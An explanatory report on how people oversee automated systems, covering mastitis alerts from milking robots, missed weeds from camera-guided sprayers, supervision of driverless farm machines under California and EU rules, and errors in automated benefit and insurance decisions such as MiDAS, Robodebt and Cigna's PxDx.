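The share of alerts that were right ranged from 0% to 100% by farm. On one farm all nine alerts were right, while on another only one of 17 was. Farms contributed as few as three alerts, so chance explains some of the variation, but it can hardly explain the gap between those two farms. A farmer therefore learns little from the average and would do better to track which alerts are right on their own farm.

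The Dutch farmers mostly ignored alerts, but the German farmers often acted on them even when the cow showed no clinical mastitis. They treated 39 of the 62 cows that never developed it during the study, mostly with anti-inflammatory drugs only, though seven received antibiotics. Some of these treatments may be commission errors. Treatment may also have prevented the disease in some cows, in which case those alerts were correct and the figure of 39% is too low.

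That figure is not comparable with the one in six calculated for Bavaria, because it includes cows that fell ill days later and nobody knows how common mastitis was in these herds. Pries and colleagues could not calculate the system's sensitivity because, as in the Dutch study, nobody examined the cows without an alert. They also could not find out what had caused the false alarms, since smaXtec keeps its algorithm secret.

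### How a targeted sprayer decides

A conventional sprayer covers the whole field with herbicide. A targeted sprayer carries cameras on its boom, the long arm that holds the nozzles, and opens a nozzle only where its software detects a weed. The best-documented example is See & Spray, which John Deere launched in 2021. John Deere (2025) reported that customers used it on more than five million acres in 2025 and cut their use of non-residual herbicides by nearly half. Non-residual herbicides kill weeds that are already up, while residual ones act in the soil against weeds that emerge later.

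In August 2026 Deere announced that customers were using See and Spray on significantly more acres than a year earlier, and that about a third of the North American sprayers on order included it, according to Farm Equipment's *Deere reports growth in See and Spray and planter technology adoption*. The cameras scan over 2,500 square feet a second. In a field with 2.4 weeds per square metre, that comes to more than 500 weeds a second, so no operator could check each decision as the machine makes it.

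*Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the machine decides where to spray. The software estimates the probability that each pixel in the picture shows a weed, a crop plant or neither. If the probability of a weed exceeds a threshold, the machine locates the weed and opens every nozzle whose droplets can reach it.

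The operator sets the threshold by choosing one of five levels of sensitivity. In the 2022 software, the highest level meant a threshold of 0.4, the medium level 0.7 and the lowest 0.9. If the software estimates the probability of a weed at 0.8, for example, the machine sprays when set to the medium level but not when set to the lowest. The operator's screen shows only a scale from lowest to highest, not how likely the machine is to hit a weed of a given size.

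K-State Agronomy eUpdate's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* explains that targeted sprayers can switch to spraying everything when the boom runs into difficulties, including very dense weeds. In a 2023 trial of another system, ONE SMART SPRAY, this happened when the leaves of tall maize hid the ground between the rows. This fallback helps only when the software can detect the problem. If the software mistakes a weed seedling for bare soil, it detects no problem and the nozzle stays shut.

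### Which weeds does it miss?

Avent and colleagues ran a small version of the sprayer through maize, cotton and soybean in five US states in 2022. They marked and measured individual weeds beforehand, added blue dye to the herbicide, and checked each weed for dye as soon as the sprayer had passed. They used the results from 7,164 weeds to estimate how often the machine would treat a typical weed in each group.

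| Weed group | Typical height | Treated at the lowest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Morning glories | 3.8 cm | 84% |
| Grasses | 3.2 cm | 70% |
| Low-growing broadleaf weeds | 1.3 cm | 69% |
| Mallow family | 1.3 cm | 63% |
| Yellow nutsedge | 7.6 cm | 56% |
| Pigweeds | 1.9 cm | 48% |

The sprayer's setting had the most effect on whether it treated a weed. For a pigweed 2.5 cm tall and wide, the chance of treatment was 91% at the highest setting, 73% at the medium one and 53% at the lowest. The sprayer treated large weeds more often, and never missed one over 25 cm. A weed's width had more influence than its height, probably because the cameras point downwards. This may be why the sprayer missed nutsedge, which has thin, upright leaves, more often than other weeds of the same height.

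When the software detects a weed, several nozzles open, and the spray also reaches nearby weeds that the software missed. Counting dyed weeds therefore overstates how many the software recognised. A machine with narrower nozzles might save more herbicide but leave more weeds unsprayed, even with identical software.

Three members of the research team worked for Blue River Technology, the John Deere subsidiary that developed the system. The company has updated the software since 2022, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The pattern is more likely to have lasted, because any camera captures less detail of a smaller plant.

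### Why farmers notice too late

Right after spraying, a missed seedling looks the same as a treated one unless the herbicide contains dye. Treated weeds take days to show damage, and the missed ones keep growing in the meantime. Young Palmer amaranth, a pigweed that has become resistant to many herbicides, can grow 29 cm in a week. Glufosinate, a herbicide that soybean farmers use against it, works poorly on weeds taller than 8 cm. Farmers usually wait about 14 days before they spray again, and by then a missed weed is easy to see but has grown too tall for glufosinate to work well.

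Jason Norsworthy, who led the research in Arkansas, explains in Lovett (2025), *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology*, that the follow-up treatment could not control pigweeds that the first had missed. These plants added their seed to the weed seeds already in the soil. A farmer who finds more weeds the next spring may have trouble tracing them to a camera's mistake, since herbicide resistance or seed from a neighbouring field could have the same effect.

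*Weed Population Impacts Using Targeted Herbicide Applications with See & Spray™* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a soybean experiment from 2022 to 2024 in which each plot received the same treatment every year, either full spraying or targeted spraying at the highest or lowest setting. On the plots with the lowest setting, the number of weeds at spraying time rose from 867 per hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third. It did not rise significantly on the other plots.

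| | Full spraying | Highest setting | Lowest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer amaranth left at harvest, plants per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Three-year increase in Palmer amaranth seedlings grown from soil samples, per square metre | 783 | 1,077 | 2,246 |
| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |
| Cost of spraying after the crop emerged, dollars per hectare | 227 | 141 | 119 |

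The sprayer's lowest setting cost only $22 per hectare less than the highest and left four times as many pigweeds to produce seed. A farmer who judged the sprayer by the harvest and the herbicide bill would still have picked the lowest setting. It was the cheapest and had the best yield, perhaps because the soybeans received less herbicide.

John Deere's pricing also rewards spraying less. In 2025 it introduced a fee of $5 for each acre of crop that the machine leaves unsprayed. This protects farmers from paying for a system that saves them nothing, but the fee is the same whether an unsprayed acre had no weeds or the machine missed them.

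Missed seedlings caused only part of the increase. The researchers also applied a residual herbicide through the targeted nozzles, so at the lowest setting less of the soil received it and more new weeds came up. Some seed may also have spread between neighbouring plots. Blue River Technology and the United Soybean Board, a farmers' organisation, paid for the study. The sponsors had little to gain from the finding that the lowest setting works badly, but an independent test of the good result at the highest setting would be useful.

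### When targeted spraying works as well as full spraying

Other trials also found no loss of weed control. In an earlier soybean trial by the Arkansas group, targeted spraying at the medium setting controlled at least 94% of Palmer amaranth, about as much as full spraying. In *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean*, Leise, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested two makes of sprayer in Nebraska and found that targeted and full spraying controlled weeds equally well three weeks after treatment.

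The Nebraska trials were not hard tests of the cameras, though. In 2022, a Greeneye sprayer saved 87% to 94% of the targeted herbicides in maize and still achieved 99% control of Palmer amaranth. But it also sprayed the whole plot with other herbicides from a second tank, and these alone achieved 93% control. In 2023, the John Deere sprayer worked in soybean without such blanket spraying, but the weeds were so dense that it saved at most 5% of the herbicide. It must have sprayed almost everything, which would explain why the result matched full spraying.

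The trials make a good case for targeted spraying at a high setting, especially if the farmer also treats the whole field. K-State Agronomy eUpdate reports poorer weed control from targeted spraying alone. One programme tested in Kansas sprayed the whole field with a basic dose, to kill small weeds the cameras had missed, and added an extra dose where they had detected a weed. This uses more herbicide, but it works even if nobody notices the missed weeds.

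Norsworthy recommends the high setting in most situations, but farmers don't always follow such advice. The medium setting was typical among about 75 Pennsylvania fields whose owners shared their data. Whether that is high enough depends on the field. Missing a few weeds does little harm if they are large or easy to kill later, but missing small, resistant pigweeds may cause problems for years.

### How comparison strips expose missed weeds

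A farmer can find out how many weeds a targeted sprayer misses by fully spraying part of the field for comparison. Temple's *Targeted-Spray Technology Tradeoffs and Patterns* describes a 2025 test of this kind in commercial soybean fields by the weed scientist John Wallace and colleagues at Penn State University. They fully sprayed some strips and used targeted spraying at the lowest setting on others, which covered only about 10% of the area. Five days later, when treated weeds would show damage, they found that the herbicide had hit 97% of weeds in the fully sprayed strips and 83% in the targeted ones. Shortly before harvest, the targeted strips had more surviving weeds. Most were only 2 to 4 inches tall and competed little with the crop, but they were producing seed.

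The fully sprayed strips matter because full spraying misses weeds too. Without them, a farmer might have blamed the cameras for all of the 17% of weeds that escaped, although about 3% would probably have escaped full spraying. A strip with no herbicide shows how many weeds would have grown without treatment. If few weeds grow there, a clean field elsewhere is weak evidence that the sprayer works.

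Suppose a farmer leaves one strip unsprayed, sprays a second fully and uses targeted spraying on a third, all of equal size. Two weeks later, the unsprayed strip has 200 living weeds, the fully sprayed one 6 and the targeted one 34. The herbicide evidently kills nearly every weed it reaches, so most of the 28 additional survivors in the targeted strip lived because the sprayer missed them, and raising its sensitivity should help. If the fully sprayed strip had 30 survivors instead, the farmer would have to suspect resistance or bad timing, and raising the sensitivity would achieve little.

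Comparing the strips doesn't take many weeds if the sprayer misses a lot. If it hits 83% of weeds and the hit rate in the other strips is 97%, checking 100 weeds in each kind of strip gives a better than 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the sprayer hits 94%, it takes about 750 weeds in each for an 80% chance. These figures assume that whether a weed is hit doesn't depend on whether its neighbours are, but weeds grow in patches, so several short strips in different places are better than one long one. The strips should include the edges of the field, where Wallace found more weeds.

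The untreated strip loses some yield and can add weed seed to the soil. A farmer can limit the damage by keeping the strip short and removing the weeds by hand after the count. With dye, the farmer would have a result on the same day, while there may still be time to spray again, but somebody would have to search the ground for seedlings a centimetre or two high.

Farmers can't rely on the sprayer's own maps to find missed weeds. Some machines record where each nozzle opened, but an unsprayed area on such a map could be free of weeds or full of missed ones. John Deere's next sprayers, for the 2027 model year, will also use their cameras to map weeds across the field, during both targeted and full spraying, according to AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026). Any seedling the software doesn't recognise will presumably be missing from that map too.

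Maps from two dates could be more useful. Weeds that survive the first spraying are larger by the second, so the cameras are more likely to detect them. If the second map shows weeds mainly where the nozzles stayed shut the first time, the sprayer probably missed them, though they could have emerged later. A fully sprayed strip would help to distinguish missed weeds from new ones.

### Too many alerts or none

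False alarms are a much bigger problem with milking robots than with weed sprayers. Each false alarm from a robot sends the farmer to check a cow that does not have clinical mastitis, and after enough of these the farmer stops checking. The sprayer acts on its own alarms, so a false one wastes a little herbicide but takes none of the farmer's attention. It therefore makes sense to set the sprayer to a high sensitivity, whereas making the robot more sensitive may only produce a longer list of alarms that nobody works through.

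Dairy farmers also get more chances than crop farmers to catch a mistake. A cow usually returns to the robot more than once a day, so an infection the robot misses may set off an alert at a later milking if it gets worse. A sprayer may treat the same field only twice in a season, and the second treatment often fails.

Better alerts could help dairy farmers check the most urgent cases first. Bausewein and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could state how likely each flagged cow is to have clinical mastitis, or use different alerts for different forms of the disease. In the Dutch study, this might have led farmers to check some of the 29 cases they skipped, but it would not have helped them find sick cows that were not on the list.

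A dairy farmer needs a check that does not depend on the robot's alerts to find cases the robot misses, just as the owner of a sprayer needs comparison strips. The Wisconsin farm's monthly cell counts were one such check, though a sick cow could go unnoticed for weeks between counts. Most of the cows in the Bavarian study already had such test results on record, so using them takes little extra work. Comparison strips take more planning, because the farmer has to mark them out before the sprayer enters the field.

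## How much supervision do unattended farm machines need?

A milking robot stays in its stall, and a person drives most targeted sprayers. Driverless tractors and weeding robots move through the field by themselves, so besides doing their work badly they can get stuck, leave the field or hit someone. A farmer can supervise such a machine in four ways:

- **On the machine.** Somebody rides along and can take over within a second or two.
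- **In the field.** Somebody stays nearby. With the orchard sprayers made by the Californian company GUSS, according to Rice Farming, one person sits in a pickup truck with a laptop and monitors up to eight machines.
- **Remote and watching.** Somebody follows the machine's cameras and position from an office.
- **On call.** Somebody does other work, or sleeps, until the machine sends an alert.

Each step down this list requires less labour but slows the response and makes the supervisor more dependent on the machine's own reports. A person on board can hear a bearing grinding, but a farmer on call finds out only if the machine has a sensor for it.

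### How many machines can one person supervise?

The standard estimate comes from two computer scientists, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It uses the neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it, and the interaction effort, which is roughly how long each intervention takes. The number of robots that one person can operate, called the fan-out, is

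neglect time / interaction effort + 1

If a weeding robot runs for 60 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 10 minutes, including the walk, six other robots can be working while the supervisor deals with one, so the fan-out is seven. Halving the intervention to five minutes or doubling the neglect time to two hours would raise the fan-out to 13. By the same formula, one person can look after eight orchard sprayers only if each runs at least seven times as long as an intervention takes, or 21 minutes if an intervention takes three.

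Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, in *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, list levels of autonomy for field robots and give a time for each. If those times are neglect times and every intervention takes 10 minutes, the formula gives these results:

| Level of autonomy | Time | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot within line of sight | 5 minutes | 1 |
| Operator on site or nearby | 1 hour | 7 |
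| One operator oversees many robots | 8 hours | 49 |
| Supervisor not on site | 3 days | 433 |

The last figure is absurd, because nobody could keep track of 433 robots. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, since the supervisor has to remember what each one was doing. A field also has room for only a limited number of robots. They therefore suggest measuring fan-out directly, by giving a person more robots than anyone could handle and counting how many are working effectively at any moment.

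### Calls at the same time, and faults without a call

The formula assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. If the seven weeding robots need help at random moments, and some interventions take longer than others, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of 16 minutes before the supervisor gets to a robot. On average, about five of the seven are working instead of six, even though the supervisor is idle almost a fifth of the time. With four robots, the average wait is about five minutes. A supervisor who seems to have too little to do may therefore have about the right number of machines.

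False alarms further reduce the number of robots one person can supervise, and the formula leaves them out too, as Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) observe in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*. If each robot raises one false alarm for every real one, and each alarm takes 10 minutes to handle, the time between calls falls to 30 minutes and the fan-out drops from seven to four.

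A fault that the machine doesn't report is more serious. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot moving quickly towards its target but about to enter a dead end. A measure based on speed counts this as time when nobody needs to intervene. The farm equivalent is a hoe that has drifted off the row and is cutting out the crop. Future Farming's *VDI conference* reports that a speaker from the robot maker Naïo recalled that in 2019 its robots still ended up in ditches and destroyed crops while hoeing. The speaker said navigation has since become very reliable. A robot in a ditch stops and somebody goes to fetch it, but a robot hoeing out sugar beet can carry on at its normal pace. At 3 km an hour, with a check once an hour, it could ruin up to 3 km of row before anybody noticed.

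A manufacturer can measure how often its robots ask for help, but somebody has to inspect the work to learn how often they should have asked. The neglect time in the formula should therefore be the shorter of how long the robot runs before it needs help and how long the farmer can tolerate not discovering a fault that the robot doesn't report.

### What a driver does in a tractor that steers itself

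The work that drivers still do on self-steering tractors suggests what a supervisor would have to take over. For *Remote Observation of Field Work on the Farm* (2021), Ju, Mandel and colleagues put three cameras on a tractor at a New York State egg producer that grows its own feed. They watched remotely during the 2019 season and could send the driver questions, which a computer read aloud. Satellite positioning kept the tractor straight, and the cultivator, which loosens the soil between rows to kill weeds, used its own cameras to stay between the plants. The driver still had to turn the tractor at the end of each row and lift the cultivator over rocks.

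He turned out to be busy, constantly monitoring all the automated systems and making small corrections, and he had to keep twisting forwards and backwards. Once he said "ROCK" and put his hand on the controls, though the researchers could see no rock. He explained that a patch of uncultivated ground usually meant somebody had lifted the tool there before to avoid one. A broken cultivator was so expensive that it was better to assume the rock was still there.

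A supervisor waiting for alerts would have received none, because the machine could not detect the rock. The driver knew how his colleagues worked, and a system lacks that kind of evidence. A farm could put some of that knowledge into a map of known rocks, but first someone has to notice that drivers are using the knowledge.

The driver had less to do as the season went on, because the plants grew large enough for the cameras to follow and he learned where he could trust the steering and where the satellite signal was weak. He then had time to look at his phone. The same machine in the same field may therefore need different amounts of supervision in May and July. Ju and colleagues recorded only ten sessions on one farm, with equipment designed for a driver, so their observations don't show how often a newer driverless machine needs help. The recordings also missed at least one important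 event, when the cultivator broke a tine shortly after a session ended and other workers had to come out to repair it.

### The most profitable amount of supervision

Supervising a robot takes labour, but so does driving out to one that has stopped. If the robot stops once a day, a farmer who lives 15 minutes from the field spends half an hour driving. If it stops every half hour, the farmer would spend the whole day driving and would do better to stay in the field.

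In *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2023) used an optimisation model of a farm, developed at Harper Adams University in England, to find the most profitable level of supervision, assuming that no law prescribed any. They compared four scenarios, which differed in how much human intervention the robots required, with two baseline scenarios. The most profitable level ranged from 13% to 85% of the machines' time in the field, depending on how many interventions the work required, where the supervisor was and how many robots were working.

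Even the highest figure is below the 100% that Maritan and colleagues say the EU and California required. They report that constant on-site supervision can make a robot more expensive than a conventional tractor. The added cost most affects small and medium farms, where autonomous machines would otherwise do the most to close the gap with large farms. Remote supervision also takes time, and *Optimal use of agricultural robot in arable crop rotation* (2023), a Dutch case study, found that the amount considerably affects how useful a robot is.

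The range is wide enough to make any single legal percentage look arbitrary, but a regulator cannot use it to decide how much supervision is safe. The model maximizes the farmer's profit, and an injury to a farmhand or a walker lowers that profit only if the farmer has to pay for it. Suppose extra supervision costs $2,000 a season and reduces the chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. If such an accident does $5 million of harm, the supervision prevents $4,000 of harm on average and is worth having. But if the farmer would pay for only a fifth of the harm, the supervision saves the farmer $800 on average, and the farmer makes more profit without it.

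The number of interventions is also a poor measure of silent faults. A robot that hoes out the crop without stopping may prompt few interventions, and the level of supervision calculated from that number would be low.

### California's operator rule

A California workplace safety rule from the 1970s requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". According to Agri-Pulse, the rule was a response to rollovers and to drivers jumping off moving machines. The Mendocino Voice (2026) explains that the operator may leave the driver's seat but must stay within 10 feet of the controls and be able to stop the machine, which may not exceed 2 mph. The rule makes no exception for fully autonomous operation.

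Manufacturers have twice asked the state to change this rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes the rules, turned down an association of equipment makers in 2019 because there was very little safety data. Monarch Tractor, which makes electric tractors that can run without a driver, filed the second petition in December 2021 and proposed a two-stage trial. A tractor technology would first run for up to 500 hours or a year with somebody on board. It would then run for another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with nobody on board but an operator on site who received an alert whenever the tractor detected an obstacle. A single close call would prevent the technology from advancing.

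The board rejected this too, by four votes to three, according to The Robot Report. Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces the rules, considered the existing data too limited to show that an autonomous tractor was as safe as a human operator. The proposed trial would not have settled the question either, because by the rule of three, 500 hours without an incident are compatible with a rate as high as one incident about every 170 hours. But the trial would have produced more evidence than anyone had, and the board's staff had recommended at least setting up an advisory committee.

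In August 2024, Cal/OSHA issued a memo that allowed driverless machines in fields with no workers present, on the grounds that an empty field is not a workplace. This suits orchard spraying, since workers have to stay away from the chemicals anyway. The memo may also cover six robots in Mendocino County that use ultraviolet light at night to control mildew on vines. The county's agricultural commissioner reads the rules that way, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed that reading, and for now a person in the field controls the robots.

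The board ordered an advisory committee in November 2024, and it met three times, most recently in August 2025. Staff then set out four options:

1. Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines around people.
2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
3. Require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before its commercial release, and users to report accidents and near misses promptly.
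4. Make no new rule for now, and rely on exemptions for individual companies.

The operator rule was unchanged at the end of August 2026. The Mendocino Voice checked every board agenda since January and found no item on autonomous equipment. The board had also not given the formal notice that starts a rule change.

### Whose injuries count?

Growers and manufacturers argue that the rule keeps people in danger, because tractor drivers can be crushed in rollovers or exposed to pesticides. The California Farm Bureau, which represents growers, calls the ban absurd because similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides. Manufacturers also object to the staff's proposals. Limits on size and speed would exclude many machines, since commercial models run at 8 to 12 mph, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*. An investor told the board that start-ups that raise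 18 months of funding at a time could not survive a year's wait for a permit.

Unions first want information on incidents and near misses. John Shutske, a safety researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and other experts favour several layers of protection: design standards, near-miss recorders, digital boundaries that the machine cannot cross, warnings for workers, and a final test of each model that will operate near people.

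The two sides are partly counting injuries to different people. Removing the driver protects the driver but still leaves people on foot at risk. A driverless tractor could reduce total injuries and still make work more dangerous for someone pruning vines in the next row. A fair comparison would need accident rates for both groups, with driven and driverless tractors.

Nobody has those rates. The committee found almost no injury data from California or abroad, largely because accident records don't distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. Companies can apply for an experimental exemption, so Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, somewhat overstated the impasse when he said unions wanted data from Californian farms that existing law made impossible to collect. But the board had been waiting for the results of an exemption that Cal/OSHA gave Monarch,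 and in November 2025 Monarch laid off 97 workers at its Californian sites. Tests in empty fields can measure how often a machine breaks down or leaves its boundary, but not how it behaves when a worker steps out from between the vines.

Testing with a nearby observer seems to be the best option, because it would produce the missing data without leaving workers unprotected. Since the observer would prevent some accidents, an absence of injuries would be little evidence that the machine is safe unattended. How often the observer had to step in would be a more useful measure.

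### The European supervisor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, covers "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning machines that can travel and work without an operator's permanent involvement. It excludes agricultural tractors that come under the EU's separate tractor law, but not the machinery mounted on them. It would normally cover a purpose-built weeding robot, but might not cover a conventional tractor converted to drive itself.

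The regulation defines supervision as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts. This is well short of the constant supervision that Maritan and colleagues described. The main requirements are:

- The machine cannot operate unless the supervisory function is active.
- The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention.
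- The supervisor can remotely stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see it and its working area, directly or on a screen.
- The machine must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or both, depending on the risk.
- The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order.

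The last requirement is sensible. An attentive supervisor might take about two seconds to see a person on a screen and press stop, and in that time a machine moving at 8 mph travels 7 metres. A supervisor in charge of several machines would usually be looking at another one. The regulation also tells designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fits what Mackworth found with his clock.

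But the alert requirement has the same weakness as the fan-out formula, because a machine can alert someone to an unforeseen situation only if its sensors detect that something is wrong. The section on supervision also sets no limit on how many machines one person can supervise, so a manufacturer or farmer has to work out how many views one supervisor can follow. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes further EU legislation that will later introduce rules specific to AI in machinery.

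### Farm advice that reaches thousands of fields

Much farm AI only gives advice, such as when to irrigate, how much fertiliser to apply or which pest is eating the leaves. It doesn't pose the collision risk of a moving machine, but one faulty model can affect thousands of farms at once. For example, an error in software used by many farms growing the same crop could lead all of them to apply too much fertiliser.

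Some researchers who study these risks propose that developers start in "digital sandboxes", supervised sites that combine simulation with real farmland. Farmers, ecologists and friendly hackers would try to make the system fail there, and developers would share anonymised reports of the failures. This resembles Monarch's stages and has the same limits. A system that works on 30 randomly chosen farms could still fail on nearly 10% of similar ones, and the trial gives little evidence about farms with different soil or weather. Trials should therefore include the conditions most likely to cause trouble, and the first farms after the trial still need close checks.

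The World Bank's *No undo button* proposes that systems already in use be backed by agronomists who know both the local fields and the software, and who "catch bad recommendations before they scale". The title refers to a smallholder who follows a wrong pest diagnosis and may lose a season's income. The paper gives no figures on how many bad recommendations agronomists catch, and agronomists would be as open to automation bias as other reviewers.

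Reviewing advice before it goes out can protect many farmers at once. Suppose a service sends weekly advice to a million farmers, but the advice comes in only 500 versions, one for each combination of crop and district. At 20 minutes per version, six agronomists with 30 usable hours a week could review everything in advance. They would catch, for example, advice to spray just before heavy rain, which would otherwise reach every farmer in a district. Agronomists couldn't review every pest diagnosis made from a photograph, because each farmer sends a different picture and wants an answer the same day. They could check a sample of the diagnoses and review in advance the treatment that the software recommends for each pest.

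## How were errors found in automated benefit, insurance and content decisions?

People outside the organisations using these systems usually found the errors. Claimants, judges, lawyers and journalists exposed the best-known failures, and the systems often kept running for months or years after the first warnings. Appeals against these decisions are a poor guide to how often a system is wrong.

Michigan's unemployment fraud system, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the health insurer Cigna's claims system all used fixed rules rather than machine learning, while social media filters rely heavily on trained models. The rule-based cases still matter for oversight because a trained model's decisions can also take effect without anyone checking them against the facts. Fixed rules should be easier to oversee, since anyone who reads a rule can see what it assumes, and correcting it fixes every later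 decision. A trained model's assumptions aren't written down, so an organisation that overlooks a bad rule for years is unlikely to notice a bad pattern in a model any sooner.

### Two systems that averaged income

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system that, among other things, looked for benefit fraud. Some of the people it flagged for fraud later sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains how it worked. Employers reported wages by quarter. If an employer did not break them down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a roofer earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and drew benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would attribute $500 in earnings to every week and flag the roofer for possibly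 hiding eight weeks of wages.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why they had felt entitled to benefits. If a claimant denied any intent but chose the answer "I needed the money", MiDAS still determined that they had committed fraud. It did the same if the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Many people never saw the questionnaire, because the system looked back six years and sent it to the last address on file. One woman who had not replied faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. The agency could take such sums from wages and tax refunds.

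Australia made much the same mistake on a larger scale from 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services took a benefit recipient's yearly earnings from tax records, divided them by 26, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove the average wrong or repay benefits. Someone who worked for half the year and truthfully reported no income for the other half appeared to have hidden earnings in 13 fortnights. The department planned to apply the method to more than 850,000 possible overpayments, according to LSJ. The New Daily (2023) reports that the department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

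Michigan later reviewed all the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, which few organisations ever do. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
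| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that a higher error rate of 93%, which is often quoted, covers only the first cases the state reviewed. In most of the reversed cases behind the 70% figure, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, so the 70% partly reflects a decision about what counts as proof.

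In Australia, the government cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging. The number of cancelled debts therefore shows how many depended on an unlawful method, but it doesn't show how many people had received the right benefits. The Royal Commission into the scheme concluded that its results were often inaccurate.

### Reviewers who added little

The Michigan investigators reviewed cases one at a time, but 44% of their fraud findings were wrong. The court explains that staff could make fraud decisions themselves but used the same decision rules as the computer. When the agency was about halfway through rechecking these cases, 72% of the reversals came from averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator who accepted the averaged wages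 had no better evidence than the computer. To find the error, someone had to ask the employer for the weekly figures, and the agency reports that it was often hard to persuade employers to provide them.

Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the lower reversal rate does not prove that they halved the errors. The number of cases the computer decided alone is also unclear. The agency estimated for the lawsuit that about 15% of findings had potentially been automatic, while its own review counted 64% as resolved by computer. An organisation can make a system look more or less supervised by changing how much a person has to do before a decision counts as human.

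The agency's staff were a stronger safeguard before automation. A contractor recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they considered such a finding too harsh. The new system removed that reluctance, some of which may have been a sound response to weak evidence.

Before Robodebt, staff in Australia looked into a case when tax records did not match reported income, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Robodebt left most of the checking to the recipient, who might need evidence of earnings from as far back as 2010. This was a poor substitute for a reviewer because many recipients knew when they had worked but could not easily prove it, and failing to prove it counted against them.

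Cigna's reviewers were doctors. A program called PxDx compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses that justified it. PBS reports that the program approved matching claims and that the rest went into batches for denial. Laws in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records. But company documents obtained by ProPublica show that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to reject 50 claims, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

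Doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 rejections. PNHP reports that Cigna gave its doctors a target of four minutes for each decision on whether to approve treatment in advance, and that some complained this was too short to do a good job. At that rate, the 300,000 claims would have needed 20,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors with six usable hours a day. Cigna said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine claims. The documents show that the doctors could not have read the files, but they don't show how many of the rejections were wrong, and many may have been correct.

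### Warnings that did not stop the system

In all three cases, somebody inside the organisation had reason to worry long before the system stopped or the public heard about it.

| System | In use from | Early warning | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Judge's ruling, April 2014 | Agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Legal advice, 2014 | Government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 |
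| Cigna's PxDx | More than ten years before 2023 | Doctors rejected claims without opening files | Journalists revealed the practice in March 2023 |

The Michigan ruling came less than seven months after MiDAS went live. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, reports that the judge threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker and blamed a "glitch" in the new system. The worker had truthfully reported leaving his job, but MiDAS apparently had no access to his report. Another judge wrote that July that the system could not read information the agency had collected. In September, a contractor told the agency that document-scanning software was not fully integrated with MiDAS.

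Each ruling settled one person's case, but the program went on making the same mistake in others. A tally of the rulings would have exposed the pattern. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings four months after claimants filed a federal lawsuit and a month after the state's auditor criticised how it handled undeliverable mail. A court did not approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people until January 2024, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

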